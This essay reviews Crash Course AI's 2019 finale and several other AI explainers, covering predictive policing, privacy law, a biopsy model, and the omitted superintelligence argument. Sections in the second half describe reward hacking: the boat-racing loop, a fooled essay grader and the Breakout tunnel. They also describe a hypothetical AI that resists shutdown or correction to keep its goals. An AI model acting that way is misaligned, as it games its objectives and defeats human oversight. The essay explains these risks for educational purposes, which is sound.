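Ashe then turns to governments' use of location data. The phone records that help a city improve its bus routes also show where people shop and whom they meet. He asks viewers to imagine that people who go out late are statistically more likely to commit crimes, and that an AI detects someone going out late for cookie dough. He asks whether the AI should call the police to watch that person, just in case.

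To use invented numbers, suppose that on a given night one in every 10,000 people who stay at home commits a crime, and five in every 10,000 who go out late do. The statistic is then correct, since people who go out late are five times as likely to offend. But if 10,000 people go out and the AI reports them all, the police will have to watch 9,995 innocent people to find five offenders. The ecological fallacy is the assumption that what is true of a group is true of each member. The AI has only one fact about you, which is also true of thousands of others, and its data doesn't include the cookie dough.

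A defender of the system could reply that police can't follow everyone and have to start somewhere. This reply would be more persuasive if the signal were stronger or the response were something milder, such as better street lighting. The defender would also have to account for how arrest records are produced, because police who watch only people who go out late will mostly arrest people who go out late.

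The scenario was less far-fetched than it may have sounded. The Chinese plan whose budget Ashe mentions also proposes, in a translation by Creemers and colleagues, AI that can forecast and warn of "major situations" and notice psychological changes in groups, to maintain social stability.

### Laws since 2019

Ashe says there are "very few laws or protections" governing what people can do with AI. That was fair for laws written specifically about AI, but older laws already covered some of his examples. The European Union's data protection law had restricted fully automated decisions with serious effects on people since 2018. That year, the US Supreme Court also ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's phone location history. California's consumer privacy law took effect five days after the episode came out.

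The biggest change since then is the EU's AI Act of 2024. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile of them, which would rule out Ashe's late-night alert. It also limits live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people. The US Congress has passed no comparable general law, and protection there depends largely on the state.

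### Six questions for one system

The breast-biopsy software that Gil and Selman mention is a good test for Ashe's six closing questions, because its developers, Manisha Bahl, Regina Barzilay and colleagues, published the details in *High-Risk Breast Lesions* (2017). The software, which the roadmap describes incorrectly, estimates which women need surgery after a biopsy has found abnormal tissue that might turn out to be cancer.

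The researchers used about 1,000 cases from one hospital in Boston, so the results may not apply to women elsewhere. This is probably "a situation where we want AI to help humans", since surgeons often remove tissue that turns out not to be cancerous. Whether AI is "the right tool to use" depends on the alternative, which was to operate on everyone. Privacy is a concern because researchers need women's ages and pathology reports, but a hospital can supply these without names.

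Ashe also asks whether anyone is auditing the model and whether it does what its developers hoped. The researchers tested it on 335 cases they had not used for training. Following its predictions would have avoided 31% of the operations on women without cancer and sent 37 of the 38 women with cancer to surgery. The other woman would have had check-ups instead, which might have delayed her diagnosis. An independent audit at other hospitals would show whether missing one cancer in 38 is typical.

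Even patients who understand AI well can judge the software only because the researchers reported its mistakes. Target, by contrast, has never published how many of its baby coupons went to women who were not pregnant.

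## Superintelligence and long-term safety, in this episode and in other explainers

Ashe's closing questions assume that people can find out when an AI system goes wrong and fix it. In 2019 some researchers worried that this might not be true of much more capable systems, but Ashe does not discuss that concern. He never mentions superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best human abilities in nearly every field) or the possibility that people might lose control of AI or even go extinct because of it. He also doesn't mention alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. He uses the phrase "scary thought experiments" just after describing police watching someone who went out for cookie dough.

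Ashe's last question, "Is this AI really doing what the developers hoped it would?", comes closest to addressing long-term safety. An alignment researcher might ask the same thing, but Ashe offers it as a check on new products, alongside questions about data and privacy. He doesn't say what people should do if the answer is no and the system is hard to stop.

### A joke with Siri

Ashe is more direct in the first episode. He lists what people hope for and fear from AI, ending the list with "the robots might try and kill us all", and assures John Green Bot that nobody is worried about him. Then he asks Siri whether AI will kill us all. Siri doesn't understand the question, and Ashe concludes that "those are still distant futures".

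Siri's failure was good evidence that Siri was harmless, but it showed little about how fast other systems would improve. "Those" also seems to cover everything on the list, including constant surveillance and job losses from automation. By the last episode, Ashe treats both as problems that have already begun.

### Goals that go wrong in the earlier episodes

The series taught viewers more about misdirected goals than its last episode suggests, though not in the obvious place, episode 9, *Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In that episode, Ashe explains how to train an AI by trial and error. The system gets a positive signal, called a reward, when it succeeds, and it learns to repeat whatever led to the reward. To teach an AI to walk, for instance, researchers reward it for standing up and moving forward. Ashe covers the difficulty of working out which actions earned the reward, but he doesn't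 warn that a system might earn it without doing what people wanted.

He gives that warning a month later, in a programming lab, Crash Course's *Let's Make an AI that Destroys Video Games* (2019). In the game, John Green Bot swims through the sea shooting trash and loses if any of it touches him. Two hundred versions of a small neural network each play a game. The program keeps the 100 with the highest scores, copies them with small random changes, and runs all 200 again. After thousands of rounds the surviving networks play well, as measured only by a scoring formula that Ashe wrote.

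He calls writing this formula "pretty much the most important part of this lab". If it rewarded only survival, he says, the robot might play "TrashAvoider" and dodge everything. If it rewarded only destroyed trash, the robot might never stop firing. So he gives one point for each second alive and ten for each piece destroyed, and subtracts two for each shot. Leaving survival aside, a shot is worth firing only if it has more than a one in five chance of hitting, since a hit earns ten points and every shot loses two.

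In episode 18 of Crash Course AI, *Algorithmic Bias and Fairness* (2019), Ashe describes the same difficulty outside games. Clarity and creativity are hard to measure, so essay-grading programs relied on things like sentence length and vocabulary. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a program whose essays made no sense but got high marks. The students fooled the grader deliberately, but an AI rewarded by the same grader could learn to write the same kind of nonsense without anyone intending it.

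Ashe comes closest to the long-term concern in episode 14, Crash Course's *Humans and AI Working Together* (2019). He says AI does not understand the moral implications of its decisions, and mentions an AI built to minimise suffering that decides to eliminate all life because nothing would then be left to suffer. He calls this "a common Sci-Fi trope". His remedy is for people to filter what AI does so that its actions match society's values. He is describing alignment without using the term, but his remedy depends on people remaining able to overrule the machine, and researchers worried that they might not be.

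### The concern as it stood in 2019

By then the subject had moved well beyond films. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) reviewed it in the academic journal *Futures*. In October 2019, two months before the last episode, Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, published *Human Compatible*, a book on the problem for general readers.

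The argument starts with a system that is both capable and general. In the Clearer Thinking interview *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021), Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, explains why generality matters. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, plays far better than any human, but it can act only within the game, so its opponents can lose only a game. A general system would act in the same world as people, who could lose much more if its goals conflicted with theirs.

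If designers give a weak system a goal that leaves out something they care about, as Ashe might have done with his game, they notice the odd behaviour, switch the system off and correct the goal. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Miles, compares this to driving at five miles an hour, when poor steering rarely does much damage, and a more powerful system to driving at 150, when the steering has to be very good.

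A capable system might also interfere with the correction, even if it didn't fear death or hate anyone. Russell's example is a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. For almost any goal, a system that plans ahead will do better if it stays switched on, keeps its present goal, and gets more money or computing power. Researchers call these instrumental goals because they are means to something else. Miles compares people's attempts to switch off or adjust a general system to moves in Go, which the system can think about in advance. If the system is better at this than people are, their attempts may fail.

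Some versions of the argument add an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems design better successors. An explosion would leave people less time to notice a mistake, but the argument doesn't depend on one. A system that people improved slowly over decades could still end up too capable for them to correct.

The argument's weakest point in 2019 was its assumption that a machine would pursue one goal consistently and plan far ahead. No existing system did this across many subjects, and nobody knew whether general AI would work that way. Michael Shermer, founding publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, argued that AI was no threat to humanity's existence. Torres (2017) replied in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* that Shermer's points had little or nothing to do with the problems safety researchers studied.

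Miles believes that a bad outcome is the default, but he also makes a more modest claim that AI will have a very large effect on the future and that nobody has a convincing technical argument that systems built with current methods will reliably do what people want. This claim is easier to defend because it doesn't require predicting what a superintelligent machine would do. It is a good reason to do safety research, but it isn't enough to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

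### Did a beginners' course need it?

Ashe gives no reason for leaving the argument out, but a teacher could defend the choice. In 2019 nobody could show students a machine that resisted being switched off. Biased software and facial recognition were already affecting people, and Ashe had less than 11 minutes, so covering superintelligence would have left less time for them. Viewers could do something about privacy, by changing their phone settings or supporting a new law, while very few would ever work on alignment. Many already knew about killer robots from films, so a short mention of superintelligence might have reinforced the wrong idea.

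This defence is weaker for an episode about the future in which Ashe talks about a robot gardener and personal robot butlers. There was also already evidence for part of the argument. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets. The program learned to circle a lagoon and keep hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Ashe could have reminded viewers of his own trash game and asked what would happen if the player were more capable than the people keeping score.

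The worry extended beyond a few outsiders. In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, the typical machine learning researcher put a 5% chance on an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction. That figure is a guess, and the researchers had no special skill at forecasting, but most people would want to hear about a 5% chance of something that serious.

Present harms and long-term risks don't always compete for attention. The essay grader and the imagined superintelligence go wrong for a similar reason, because people reward what they can measure and get something they didn't want. A whole episode on superintelligence would have been hard to justify in a beginners' course in 2019, but a 100-word paragraph would have been easy to include. Without one, the idea appears in these episodes only as a joke with Siri and a science-fiction trope.

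### The 2017 finale

Crash Course had covered the subject for a similar audience two years earlier in *The Future of Computing* (2017), the last episode of its computer science course. The host, Carrie Anne Philbin, devotes about 400 words to whether AI will surpass human intelligence, nearly four times as many as Ashe devotes to the prospects for AGI.

Like Ashe, Philbin says AI as general and capable as a human is a long way off. She estimates that the computers of 2017 had roughly the calculating power of a mouse, and that a human brain had 100,000 times as much. She says computers might close the gap in as little as a decade. Their power would have to double about every seven months, since a 100,000-fold increase takes between 16 and 17 doublings. At the traditional rate of one doubling every two years, it would take about 33 years, and she says processors were no longer keeping up that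 rate. Philbin jokes that mice can't fold laundry either, and admits that processing power is a narrow way to think about intelligence.

Philbin then explains how progress might "snowball" if a superintelligence began to design and train new versions of itself. People often call this the singularity. She credits the word to the mathematician John von Neumann and reads out a quotation, but the wording comes from his friend Stanislaw Ulam, who was summarising a conversation with him.

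She also presents the opposing argument of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who said progress would run into a "complexity brake" because each advance gets harder as the problem grows more complex. A graph of progress would then look like an S, rising steeply and levelling off, instead of climbing ever faster. This is a serious objection to a sudden explosion but a weaker one to superintelligence itself, because the curve could level off far above human ability as easily as below it.

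Philbin then asks what superintelligent machines would do with us. Some people expect them to look after humanity, running the farms and curing diseases. Others ask why they would bother, since humans have not become the "benevolent caretaker of ants". She then turns to films in which people are at war with their own machines, though the ant comparison suggests indifference rather than hostility. A builder who pours concrete over a nest has nothing against the ants and just wants a house there, which is closer to what Bostrom and Russell feared. Philbin doesn't explain how a machine might end up with a goal that conflicts with ours.

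Crash Course had therefore split the argument between two courses. In 2017 Philbin explained how machines might become far more capable than people, but not how their goals could go wrong. Ashe covered that in 2019, but only for machines too weak to do much harm. Neither host connected the two ideas, though a student who took both courses could have.

### Other explainers of 2018 and 2019

Some explainers of the time did give the whole argument. In *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, Piper (2018) answered nine questions for readers of the news site Vox, and covered why it is hard to predict what advanced systems will do and the possibility that AI will improve itself. CHAI (2018), a research centre at Berkeley that Russell founded, noted that the article quotes Russell and his colleague Rosie Campbell.

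Tom Scott, a British YouTuber, used fiction instead. His six-minute video came out on 6 December 2018, according to TheTVDB's *The Artificial Intelligence That Deleted A Century* (2023). In Scott's story, a streaming company builds an AI called Earworm to remove copyrighted material with as little disruption as possible. In the last week of 2028, Earworm makes humanity forget more than a century of pop culture. TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling, calls this a new take on the paperclip maximiser, Bostrom's imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything it can reach into them. Earworm also stops all research on other AI, because only another AI could rival it. Stopping that research is an instrumental goal, which Scott makes easy to follow without using the technical term. The story proves nothing about real systems, but it shows that a general audience could understand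 the idea in less time than Ashe had.

Miles's videos suggest there was an audience for more detail. Greenberg says some of the ones on technical topics have close to a million views, and Miles thinks people overestimate how much they have to simplify. But his viewers chose the subject, and students following a course may be less patient. Miles also had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on such risks, so he was not a neutral judge of the subject's importance.

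Television-style documentaries were closer to Ashe's approach. *The Age of A.I.*, a YouTube series hosted by the actor Robert Downey Jr., began nine days before Ashe's last episode. Its eight episodes mostly cover uses of AI, such as artificial limbs, greenhouses and the search for aliens, and none has loss of control as its main subject. PBS, which co-produced Crash Course AI, had broadcast a much darker film in November, Frontline's *In the Age of AI* (2019), about China's ambitions, lost jobs and mass surveillance. It lasts almost two hours, which gave it more time than Ashe had, and AI4K12's catalogue recommends it for an older audience, high school and up.

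Even so, superintelligence gets only a few seconds. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and AI scientist, says it is a "myth" that because AI is so good at a single task, we will one day wake up enslaved. Excellence at one task is indeed no reason to expect this, but the serious argument was about general systems. A scene about the video game Breakout is more relevant. DeepMind's program, given only the goal of winning, learned to tunnel through the side of a wall of bricks and send the ball around the top. The narrator rightly calls this creative. It is also an example of a machine reaching its goal in a way its designers hadn't taught it, which is harmless only if the goal is a good one.

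The film's experts worry more about the goals of AI's owners. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist, warns that the companies that control algorithms may not share the goals of their users. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, says that current uses of AI aren't necessarily "aligned with the goals of building a better society", and that democracy is under threat. He later came to share the larger worry too, and in 2023 he signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

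| Subject | Philbin's finale (2017) | Ashe's finale (2019) | Frontline (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI | "A long way" off | Possibly impossible; "nowhere near" the films | Lee: AI is "nowhere close to displacing humans" |
| Dates | Computing power of a human brain perhaps by 2027 | None for AGI | None for general AI; Lee expects AI to threaten half of jobs within about 15 years |
| Superintelligence | Explained, with an objection | Not mentioned | Lee calls enslavement by AI a myth |
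| Misdirected goals | Not explained | One closing question | Companies' goals may differ from users' |
| Jobs | At length | Briefly | At length |
| Bias and privacy | One sentence on surveillance | One sentence on bias, more on privacy | Surveillance at length; hiring and bail software briefly |
| Advice to the audience | Learn about computing | Stay educated and involved; ask six questions | Little; Bengio warns against racing ahead |

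Ashe's silence was therefore normal for a general introduction in 2019, although Scott and Piper had shown that it was not the only option.

### Futures of AI, 2025

Crash Course returned to the subject in November and December 2025 with *Futures of AI*, a five-episode series hosted by Kousha Navidar. The preview, *What are the possible Futures of AI?*, explains that AI was changing too fast for a full course of 12 or more episodes. The channel also promises never to tell viewers what to think.

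The first two episodes are about the history of AI and its effects on society, including work and the environment. The third, Crash Course's *How close are we to the worst case scenario?*, returns to Philbin's subject, superintelligence. It covers "recursive progress", in which each advance helps people and computers make the next one, and how powerful AI could become. The fifth is about governing AI within and between countries, a subject Ashe had covered by remarking on how few laws there were.

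The fourth episode, *The Alignment Problem Explained*, covers deliberate misuse, alignment and instrumental goals, so the mini-series includes both halves of the argument. Ashe had treated an AI that ends all life to prevent suffering as a stock science fiction idea. Six years later, Crash Course introduces this episode by asking whether a robot dedicated to a good cause could destroy the world, and answers, "Well, maybe."
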